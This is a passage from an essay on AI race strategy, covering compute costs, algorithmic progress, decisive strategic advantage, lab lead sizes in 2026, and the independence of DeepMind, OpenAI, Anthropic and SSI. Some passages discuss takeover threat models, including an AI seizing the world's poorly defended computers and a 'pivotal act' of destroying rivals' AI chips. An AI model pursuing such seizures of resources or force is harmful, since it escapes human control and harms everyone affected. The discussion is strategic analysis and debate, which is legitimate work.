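Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that even if Byrnes is right about the brain, a small team would probably still lose. He argued that a new kind of AI will first exist in a weak, inefficient form, and that a group with a very large cluster of chips will be able to get useful work out of it long before anyone can train the efficient version on a gaming card. He expects this gap to be more than a year. By the time the small team's method worked, someone else would have a system that automates large parts of AI research.

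Greenblatt also doubts that a project will be short just because its core ideas are simple. The main ideas behind modern LLMs would fit in a thirty-page guide, but researchers still took years to get from the first LLMs to today's.

Byrnes pointed to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and chess. He said that getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it far better than any human took very little more. Greenblatt estimates that the second step in Go needs perhaps 30 to 300 times more compute. A frontier lab might free up that much by pausing its other projects, but a team that had already spent its budget could not.

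Byrnes answers that the weak form may do nothing that LLMs cannot already do, in which case it will attract little money or attention until it is almost finished. Another participant in the discussion supported him with an analogy. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that each did something useful, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. People trying to copy the brain could be in the same position.

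If a half-finished version would be useful, the labs will probably notice it and scale it up first. A small team might finish before they notice if it wouldn't be, but the team would have to keep its staff and funders for years with nothing impressive to show them. Most new technologies have been useful in cruder forms first, as Byrnes himself largely concedes, so the labs seem more likely to win even if he is right that a cheap method exists.

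Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks the idea of nine people taking over the world with AI looks even less likely than it did during the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, because AI projects now cost billions of dollars. In his view, the argument had moved on to whether a company worth $10 trillion could suddenly grow to $300 trillion.

### What it costs to work at the frontier

Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, which almost any funded research group could have afforded. Today's large training runs use about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. Karpathy paid about $3 an hour for each of his data-centre chips. At 40% of their top speed, a hundred thousand such chips would take about a month to complete a run of that size. It would cost roughly $200 million, nearly five thousand times as much as GPT-2.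 A single gaming card would need something like thirty thousand years. These are rough calculations, and labs that own their chips will pay a different price.

A well-funded small team could perhaps pay for one such training run, but not for all the work that precedes it. Labs run many experiments to find out which changes are worth including, and they pay experts to write new training material. Byrnes believes AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on that material. A group that spent its whole budget on a single run would have to guess which changes to include, and would have no money left to try again if it guessed wrong.

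The difference in staff is smaller, but AI agents are widening it. The 130 research staff in Anthropic's poll would already outnumber a small team several times over, and the labs have far more compute for running agents. A small team can rent agents too, but only at the market price and only with models that the labs have chosen to release.

### Do good ideas need a lot of compute?

A small team's best hope is that ideas can make up for a shortage of compute, so it matters how well past ideas have done this. Researchers measure a new method's gain by how many times more compute the old method would need to reach the same result. If the old method needs three times as much, the gain is three. The gain is the same at every scale for some methods but grows with the size of the training run for others.

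The second kind has mattered much more, according to MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The Transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM, gave about a sixfold gain over it in very small runs of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and a 28-fold gain in runs a hundred times larger. The researchers estimate that the gain was about 91-fold at the scale the Transformer's inventors used in 2017. Another large gain came in 2022, when DeepMind researchers corrected a common mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training text. The correction makes almost no difference in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations but gives a tenfold or greater gain at the frontier.

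The researchers estimate that training became about 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025, but would have become only 155 times more efficient if everyone had kept to runs of 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Most of the other methods they tested gave small gains, which together come to less than a factor of ten.

These numbers measure how well a model predicts text, which is only part of what makes it useful, and the largest ones are extrapolations. But they suggest two problems for a small team. First, it may not be able to tell that an idea is good, because the benefit appears only in runs it cannot afford. Nobody working at 10<sup>20</sup> operations would have had much reason to make the 2022 correction. Second, richer groups may gain more from a small team's discoveries than the team does. A small team could well have discovered the Transformer, because a sixfold improvement is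 easy to notice, but anyone with a larger cluster would then have gained far more from it.

The reasoning models of the last few years, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering, fit this pattern. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of AI ability, and attributes this to reasoning models. So a single idea can change the speed of the whole field. But OpenAI, a frontier lab, released the first of these models, and Forethought notes signs that the training method works poorly on small models.

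It is less clear whether a shortage of compute would stop AI from speeding up AI research. Forethought thinks the history could support either answer. Past improvements would have come much more slowly if compute had stayed the same, and perhaps future ones would too. But each increase in compute may make new improvements possible, which a lab's AI systems could then work through without more chips. Neither possibility helps a small team. If research stalls without more compute, the team will stall first, and if new improvements depend on large clusters, it will not have access to them.

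One piece of evidence suggests that research can be inexpensive. METR describes work from January 2026 in which Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a simple model and very little computing power to beat the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. If this approach worked generally, a few people with a modest budget could make discoveries quickly.

But METR also looked at two long-running public contests in which people train a small model as quickly as they can, one for text and one for recognising images. These contests are a good test for a small team because almost anyone can afford to enter them. LLMs have contributed to the records in both, but by August 2026 neither showed a clear speed-up, which METR found puzzling. One possible reason is that people had already found most of the easy improvements. Byrnes thinks tuning a rough first version of a program for its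 hardware can make it perhaps twenty times faster, but that there is always a limit.

### What a small team gets for free

A small team can start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. Several companies publish them, including Alibaba, with its well-known Qwen family, and DeepSeek, whose models are also well known and which has described its training methods in detail. Using one of these models saves the team the cost of the original training run. The team can also look inside the model, train it further for research, and run it without telling a frontier lab what they are working on. With Karpathy's free code, even a beginner can train a small LLM from scratch in an afternoon.

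Matching what the labs did earlier also takes steadily less compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* examines how much compute a newcomer needs to reach a level of ability that someone else has already reached. One reading of the data suggests that this amount falls by a factor of 60 each year, and another suggests a factor of 16. The paper's overall guess for the coming year is a factor of 20, with an 80% chance that the true number is between 2 and 200. The yearly factor may be lower than it appears, because newer models have often had more practice on the kinds of questions in the tests.

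These rates suggest how far behind a small team would be. Suppose it has a thousandth of the compute that a lab used for its latest model. If the compute needed to match that model falls by a factor of 20 a year, the team can match it after about 2.3 years. At a factor of 200 it would take 1.3 years, and at a factor of 2 it would take ten. A two-year delay is fine for many purposes, but not for a team that has to be first, because the labs will have advanced further by then.

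Open-weight models make it much easier for a small team to do useful research, but they hardly improve its chance of getting ahead, because every other group can download them too. Yudkowsky saw this problem in Engelbart's position. When most of a team's progress comes from outside, its own discoveries add only a little to what everyone already has.

### A worked example

This illustration is the author's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that the speed of research is the square root of the product of compute and labour. A group with four times as much of both then goes four times as fast, while a group with four times the compute and the same number of people goes only twice as fast. If a small team has a thousandth of a lab's compute and a fiftieth of its labour, the product is 50,000 times smaller. The square root of 50,000 is about 224, so the team's research is about 224 times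 slower than the lab's.

The team would be far slower whichever formula is used, from 50 times slower if compute did not matter at all to 1,000 times slower if only compute mattered. As AI agents take over more of the research, groups will buy more of their labour with compute, so the team's share of labour would also fall towards a thousandth and its disadvantage would grow towards a factor of 1,000.

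A head start does not help much either. At this rate, the lab could repeat ten years of the team's work in a little over two weeks, if it knew what to work on.

That condition may not hold. The formula assumes that both groups are doing the same research and that an hour of work or compute is equally productive for both. Better judgement could make the team's hours more productive, but they would have to be more than 200 times as productive, and the labs can hire people with good judgement too. More plausibly, the two groups would be working on different things. If the labs spent years improving LLMs while the team worked on an approach that turned out to need a tiny fraction of the effort, the team could win despite being much slower.

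This is essentially Byrnes's scenario. It requires that a route exists that needs far fewer resources, that this particular team finds it, and that the labs don't find it or hear of it before the team has finished. The last condition is very hard to meet, because a lab that learned the method when the team still had four years of work left could finish in about a week. Secrecy would therefore matter more to the team than almost anything else. The team would have to keep the method secret even when the new AI first does something impressive, which is when they will most want to show it to investors.

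### Is care itself a handicap?

The discussion so far has assumed that the small team is no more careful than its rivals. Shane Legg doubted that MIRI would be first partly because it was careful. In his comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described its plan as first finding an extremely robust solution to the problem of Friendly AI, and only then building a powerful AI. He thought finding that solution would take longer than it would take somebody else to build the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on this order was unlikely to win. He also expected a team with no concrete design to miss important safety problems.

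In the example above, a team that spent half its compute and half its people on safety would be about 450 times slower than the lab instead of 224. Legg's objection is more serious because it is about the order of the work. If the team has to solve safety before it starts building, a rival can build during that whole time, and nobody knows how long solving safety will take.

Yudkowsky replied that the search for a Friendly AI is ordinary AI research in which the researcher has ruled out the many designs that would not stay stable. He did not see safety as a separate part added to an AI. If he was right, much of the safety work would also be progress towards the AI itself, and the delay would be shorter than Legg feared. But the team would still have fewer designs to choose from than its rivals, who could use anything that worked.

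Legg developed the point in a talk in London on Halloween 2009. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that he expected many groups to be working on brain-like AI by the early 2020s. Those with promising results would get access to the largest supercomputers of the time, and there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI. The details were partly wrong, since the leading systems learn from text and owe little to neuroscience. But he was right that powerful AI would come before a theory of how to make it safe, and that small groups would need very large computers to finish building it.

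In a blog post that year, which *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes, he called MIRI's approach "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it almost certain to fail. He proposed instead an organisation that would work like a venture capital firm. It would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once one team began to make serious progress, everyone would focus on making its design as safe as possible. This would be faster, but it leaves the hardest safety work until the end, when there may be little time for it, and it assumes that one of the funded teams will win.

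Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, gave the best answer to Legg. He argued that getting there faster is pointless unless the team knows its plan leads to a good outcome. A team that skips the safety work to win only ensures that it causes the disaster itself. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a later post about the institute, accepts that a purely theoretical approach would make sense even with a low chance of finishing first, if every other approach were certain to end in disaster. But it adds that people who think their own strategy is impossible should also look for a possible one, at least as a fallback.

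Nesov is right about what a careful team should do, but that does not make the team more likely to win. If Legg's forecast is also right, a team that keeps to its standards will probably finish behind a rival that has none. If it lowers them to keep up, it loses its main reason for entering the race.

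## Would being first give the winner a lasting lead?

Even if a small team finishes first, perhaps because it found a cheap method that the labs had missed, it achieves little if a rival catches up three months later. The argument for trying to be first works only if the team gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014).

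### When a lead becomes decisive

Bostrom compared the length of the lead with the length of the takeoff. If takeoff is over in days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else has started, because competitors are rarely only days or weeks apart. If it takes decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none is likely to be strong enough to overpower the others. A takeoff of months or a few years could produce either outcome. In past races for important technologies, such as the atomic bomb, the runner-up was usually between a few months and a few years behind.

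The winner also has to keep its discoveries to itself and be willing to use them. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not use that advantage to take over the world. Bostrom thought a superintelligent AI might hesitate less than a government, whose members disagree with one another and are unsure of winning.

Most technologies don't give the winner a lasting lead, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog post about competition with China. Edison got rich from electricity and Benz from cars, but the balance of power hardly changed, and every developed country now has both technologies. The post makes an exception for a fast takeoff, in which a country that was six months ahead in the evening might have fusion and starships by morning. But nobody could debug an AI that improved so much in one night. A faster takeoff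 makes a lead more valuable but leaves the winner less time to check that its AI still does what it should, so a careful team may not be able to have both a decisive lead and enough time to be careful.

### A worked example

By the author's own calculation, if everyone's AI doubles in capability every *D* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, the leader's AI is 2<sup>L/D</sup> times as capable as its rival's. With a three-month lead, that is 1.19 times if capability doubles yearly and 8 times if it doubles monthly.

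Now suppose that the rival learns everything the leader discovers after a delay. The delay replaces the three months in the formula:

| Capability doubles every | No leaks, three-month lead | Rival copies after one month | Rival copies after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| 3 months | 2.00 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| 1 month | 8.00 | 2.00 | 1.17 |

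If a leader's rivals get leaks that are a week old, a leader whose AI doubles every month is no further ahead than one whose AI doubles every year and never leaks.

If a rival steals the leader's finished model once, the two are level that day, and what happens next depends on who has more compute. If the side with more compute doubles its capability every month and the other side every two months, the first will be 2.8 times as capable after three months. A frontier lab could therefore regain its lead over a thief with less compute, but a small team would soon fall behind a lab that stole its model.

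The formula leaves out a lot. Nobody can measure capability as a single number that doubles, or knows what ratio would be decisive. A project whose AI is eight times better at research does not have eight times the power of its rivals, because power also depends on things like military force, which some rivals have.

### What lets one competitor dominate

In November 2008 Robin Hanson asked what makes the best firm much better than the runner-up when several compete to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. His list grew to fifteen factors, and Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and suggested more. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts.

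The most obvious factor is resources, which are extremely unequal in AI. This helps the labs stay ahead of small groups, but it does not separate the richest labs from one another. A single giant training run also matters less than outsiders tend to think. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that number in one run, although it would still need huge amounts of compute for experiments. If so, much of a lab's lead consists of better methods, which are much easier to steal than computing hardware.

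Hanson also expected bigger gaps where the design is "lumpy", meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones. The history of large language models looks fairly lumpy, since the Transformer and one correction to training practice account for so much of the progress. But a crucial idea gives a lasting lead only if others don't learn of it, and Google researchers published the Transformer, which everyone then used.

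This makes information leaks the most important item on the list for a small team. Early in the history of life, one form seems to have eliminated every other. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, and Hanson's main explanation was that people could copy one another more easily. He wrote that anyone worried about one competitor dominating should want more of the things that keep competitors close together. The small team's plan did the opposite by relying on secrecy to stay ahead.

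Bostrom looked at leaks again in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). The big AI companies then regularly presented their latest work at conferences, partly because good researchers want to publish and build a reputation. Ideas also spread when staff changed jobs. Bostrom pointed out that copying takes time and effort, so an inventor has a short monopoly even on an idea that is free to everyone. The faster progress is, the larger the lead this gives the inventor. In the table, a month's delay in copying puts the inventor 6% ahead in capability when capability doubles yearly and 100% ahead when it doubles monthly.

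Bostrom thought more openness would make it less likely that a small group could keep the benefits of AI for itself, but that it could also make the race closer and lead developers to drop safety measures that take time. The labs have since become less open. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

Cumulative advantage means that winning one round helps a competitor win the next. Successful labs get more revenue and attract more researchers, which should make their leads grow. Yudkowsky focused mostly on cumulative advantage and on a factor he added, recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought these two factors explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood recursivity and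 saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than people with good tools.

AI is already speeding up AI development, judging by METR's estimate that it accounts for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. But several labs are using AI to improve AI, so they may all speed up without any one getting far ahead. Recursive self-improvement also makes theft more damaging, because a stolen model can do research for the thief.

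Yudkowsky mentioned another way a lead could become permanent. An AI could take over the world's poorly defended computers and then defend them against other AIs. Rivals could use the same good design and have ideas as good as the leader's, but they would lack the machines they needed to catch up.

A small team's lead would be unusually fragile in most of these ways. If it rested on a single insight that was cheap to implement, as Byrnes expects, the lead would last only about as long as the insight stayed secret, unless takeoff finished before then.

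### How large the leads were in late 2026

The top labs are very close in capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Gemini model had been since February.

By the end of November both leaders had released better models. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4. Anthropic's best unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, so the three-point gap represents a little under a month of progress. This may overstate Anthropic's lead, because it tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with the public ones.

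Released models do not show the whole lead. Anthropic's best internal model in November scored 186.3, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, or about two months of progress at the same rate. OpenAI also has a stronger unreleased model, but Anthropic does not know its score. A lab could get some way ahead before its rivals or the public found out.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage.

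Open-weight models, which small groups can use too, are also fairly close behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days they took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. On December 3, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The gap is wider for hacking and other computer security tasks. Barry found, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that the best open-weight model matched closed models from half a year earlier.

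Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete. This length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so by the formula above they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. Mozilla also found that the length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months, which would close the gap in less than a year if both trends continued. Although Mozilla campaigns for open technology and its figures are from September, before the newest closed models came out, they suggest that the leaders were not pulling away at that point.

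### Are the leaders pulling away?

On November 22 OpenAI released data that seemed to show its progress speeding up sharply. The data cover pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better and a perfect predictor would score zero. OpenAI tested 13 models on part of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

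GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model 0.732. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

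Anthropic published its own curve twelve days later, and it also became much steeper in 2026. Three models in a row between June 2024 and February 2025 had a loss of 0.279, which then fell to 0.250 by April 2026 and 0.225 by November. The two companies test on different text, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. If both leaders sped up in the same year, neither has obviously left the other behind.

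Loss is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index.

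Progress on the capability indexes has sped up much less than progress on the loss. METR offers only a hypothesis to explain this, that models differ in how well they use long outputs, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The sudden change at OpenAI may have a less dramatic explanation. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the two-year backlog of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around the time of the break in similar terms. If so, the curve will flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog. This seems plausible for OpenAI, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that its pretraining hardly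 improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. It seems less plausible that Anthropic happened to be clearing a backlog in the same months.

In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that this put the company in the lead. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025, and Anthropic then caught up. The blogger suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, OpenAI's advantage from a major new method lasted little more than a year.

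None of these leads is close to decisive at the present speed, since one to three months is a small lead if capability takes half a year to double. But if Cotra is right that the acceleration might compound, a three-month lead could become dangerous without getting longer, because the leader could gain an enormous advantage in capability before rivals caught up.

### Spending the lead on safety

The supporters of a careful team wanted a lead for what it would let the team do, such as slow down. A team that is a year ahead can spend most of that year checking and improving its system and still finish first.

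Anthropic recently tried a small version of this. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to work on alignment and on protecting its models from theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But research continued in the meantime, and in a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He admits that the model behind this estimate probably understates this effect slightly.

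Lifland prefers a different measure, a waiting period during which a lab may not use a new model for AI research. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait. Lifland's median estimate is that if Anthropic kept this up throughout takeoff, AI would fully automate AI research about two weeks later. He believes that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years of slowdown, and no American lab is anywhere near that far ahead of China. A lab could perhaps do several years' worth of safety research in a few months by giving the work to its AI, but it would have to trust the AI's results before showing that the AI was safe.

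Slowing down also leaves a lab with more discoveries that others could steal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that if labs stop training better models but keep looking for better methods, they build up unused discoveries. A leak would then let somebody else jump ahead. A lab also has to keep advancing to have a lead it can use to slow down, and Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

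### Pivotal acts and Critch's objection

MIRI's alternative was to use the lead for a single pivotal act, such as destroying the world's advanced AI chips, that would stop the other projects from ever catching up. If the act worked, a lead of a few months would be enough. This is the only version of the plan in which a short lead is clearly sufficient, and it requires an AI powerful enough to carry out such an act and safe enough to be instructed to do so.

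In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued against the idea that a team with a safe AI should shut down every other AI project by force, even if nobody got hurt. He knew a number of people who believed this was the best or only way to avoid catastrophe. Critch thought the arguments for it were flawed and that the intention itself did harm long before anybody could carry it out. An organisation that plans to shut down all the others gives them good reason to treat it as an enemy. They will be less willing to share safety research with it and will try harder to build the AI first, which makes the race more dangerous.

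In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many people and institutions could change humanity's course together through a series of smaller acts. He accepted that this takes more coordination, but thought it might be more practical in the end and would involve less extreme risks.

Defenders of pivotal acts answer that the coordination may never happen, and that a team able to stop the last careless project would be wrong to hold back for the sake of good relations. One critic of Critch's posts liked the idea of a pivotal process and objected only to making pivotal acts taboo. Another participant sided more with Critch, because thinking in terms of pivotal acts makes people consider only sudden, drastic moves.

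Critch could be right about the harm even if his opponents are right that nothing milder will work. The main disagreement is over whether rivals can coordinate in time, and the loss data are a small piece of evidence that they might. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's data would show competitors where the company stood, but he published it anyway so that the labs could discuss common limits on how capable their models may become. Kaplan disagreed about the measure but released Anthropic's figures in return. The companies have not agreed on a limit, but it is hard to imagine either showing its figures to a rival that had announced a plan to shut it down.

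## Have independent groups stayed independent, and what did their entry do to the race?

Three of today's leading AI developers, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, began as small groups whose founders worried about what others would do with powerful AI. Their histories are the closest thing to a test of the small-team plan.

A group can lose its independence when someone else gains the legal power to overrule the founders, usually by buying the company or controlling its board. The founders can also keep legal control but depend so heavily on an investor, a supplier or their own staff that they cannot use it. This dependence is harder to see from outside, and often nobody notices it until the founders try to do something unpopular.

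### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". Some of the company's early money came through the Singularity Institute's circle. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Wei Dai, 2025) recounts that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Dai is the computer engineer whose criticism of MIRI's plan started the 2025 dispute about it.

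In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports at the time. DeepMind had a few dozen staff and no product. Hassabis has said he wanted Google's computers and did not want to spend his time raising money. Google agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board, but it never published the board's membership. There is little sign that the board ever constrained anything.

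DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for a legal structure more like a charity's, in which Google would keep funding DeepMind but would not fully control the most powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and assigned the combined group to work on products that compete with ChatGPT. In February 2025, Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

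Hassabis runs the merged laboratory and may well have more influence over AI there than he would have had at an independent company that couldn't afford the computers. But DeepMind's safeguards did not bind its owner for long, even though DeepMind negotiated them when its bargaining position was strongest, with Facebook also trying to buy it.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's founders entered the race largely because Google owned DeepMind. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could almost certainly not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This was the Singularity Institute's argument, with Google as the rival. The email became public in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

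OpenAI launched that December as a non-profit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers announced $1 billion in pledges, but by OpenAI's account it received less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. In 2017 its leaders worked out that they would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for compute, and began planning a company that could take investors' money.

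They could not agree on who would control it. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to own most of the shares and be chief executive. In September 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, warned him by email that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an AI dictatorship, and that he was afraid of Hassabis creating one. Musk later proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, and left the board in February 2018.

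The next year OpenAI set up a profit-making subsidiary that capped its investors' returns. Microsoft invested $1 billion, supplied the computers, and later committed over $10 billion more. The non-profit's board kept the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

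The directors had the kind of authority that a careful small team would write into its rules, but they did not have the loyalty of the staff, and Microsoft owned the computers. Whatever one thinks of the board's reasons, a small team's board that wanted to stop a dangerous project could find itself in the same position.

OpenAI's safety commitments have a mixed record. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on superintelligence alignment. It closed the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and the team's other leader had left. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised that if a careful project with good values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing and help. OpenAI has never applied this clause, and since the charter lets OpenAI judge who qualifies, a small team would be unwise to rely on it.

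In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a social mission against profit. The non-profit kept the right to appoint the board and about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. The same year, the chip maker NVIDIA announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of computing systems. The full $100 billion would be more than 700 times what OpenAI's donors had given. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman now want the labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

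### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Yudkowsky had imagined something similar in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, a document from November 2017. He wrote that if he had a lot of money and wanted a serious safety project to come out of OpenAI, he would start a separate organisation with whichever OpenAI researchers passed a screening. He also thought hardly anyone had the right mindset to lead it, so he might not have approved of Anthropic.

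Anthropic explained in March 2023 why it worked at the frontier. It argued that some of the most serious safety problems may appear only in models close to human ability, so studying them requires such models. It also worried about speeding up AI progress, so it held back the first version of Claude, finished in 2022, until others had released comparable systems.

One of Anthropic's first large investors was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had also invested in DeepMind and given money to MIRI. Investors like him could not provide the billions that Anthropic later raised. Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024, and Google also invested billions. Both took minority stakes without board seats. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and it created a trust that can choose a majority of its directors and whose members own no shares in the company. This is probably the most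 serious attempt by any frontier lab to take investors' money without giving them control, but nobody has yet seen the trust overrule the company on something that would cost it billions.

Anthropic has weakened its main safety promise. Its 2023 policy committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to stop on its own, reasoning that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This may be correct, but the same argument justified entering the race, so a company that accepts it will seldom find a good time to leave.

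Others object that Anthropic now keeps the best tools for itself. In a June 2026 comment that Willison quotes, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard complained that Anthropic uses its top model for frontier AI research while restricting others who try to do the same. Howard doesn't want self-improvement slowed down, but he argued that a company that does, and that has the best model, should make sure it can't use that model for frontier research either.

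The company has since acquired many more owners. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, mentions its stock market listing on November 19. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) points out that a company about to sell shares has an interest in showing that its progress is accelerating. This interest is a reason to read the company's figures with some caution, and it shows how much the incentives have changed since Anthropic held Claude back.

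### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) the next month with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. He had watched a non-profit turn into a product company, and SSI's design looks like a response. In its founding statement, SSI promised "one goal and one product" and a business model "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". It planned to increase capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, but did not explain how anyone would tell whether it was.

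Hetzner (2024) pointed out that SSI had not explained how a company with nothing to sell would pay its bills and reward its investors. So far, it has done so by raising more money. SSI has raised over $7 billion and is valued at $32 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), without releasing a notable model or research paper.

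SSI has been less successful at staying apart from the large companies. Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had both invested by April 2025, a source told Reuters (*Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*). That summer, after Meta had reportedly tried to buy SSI, SSI's chief executive, Gross, left for Meta's superintelligence group. Sutskever replaced him and said publicly that SSI was not for sale and had the compute it needed.

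A year later SSI needed much more compute, and in July 2026 it announced a partnership that would increase its supply tenfold, along with a substantial new investment from Nvidia. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said in the announcement (NVIDIA, 2026). Nvidia, which sells chips to all of SSI's rivals, agreed to the deal after getting what it called rare access to SSI's closely guarded research. There is no evidence that Nvidia passed anything on, but SSI apparently could not get the compute without giving up some of the secrecy that a small team would depend on.

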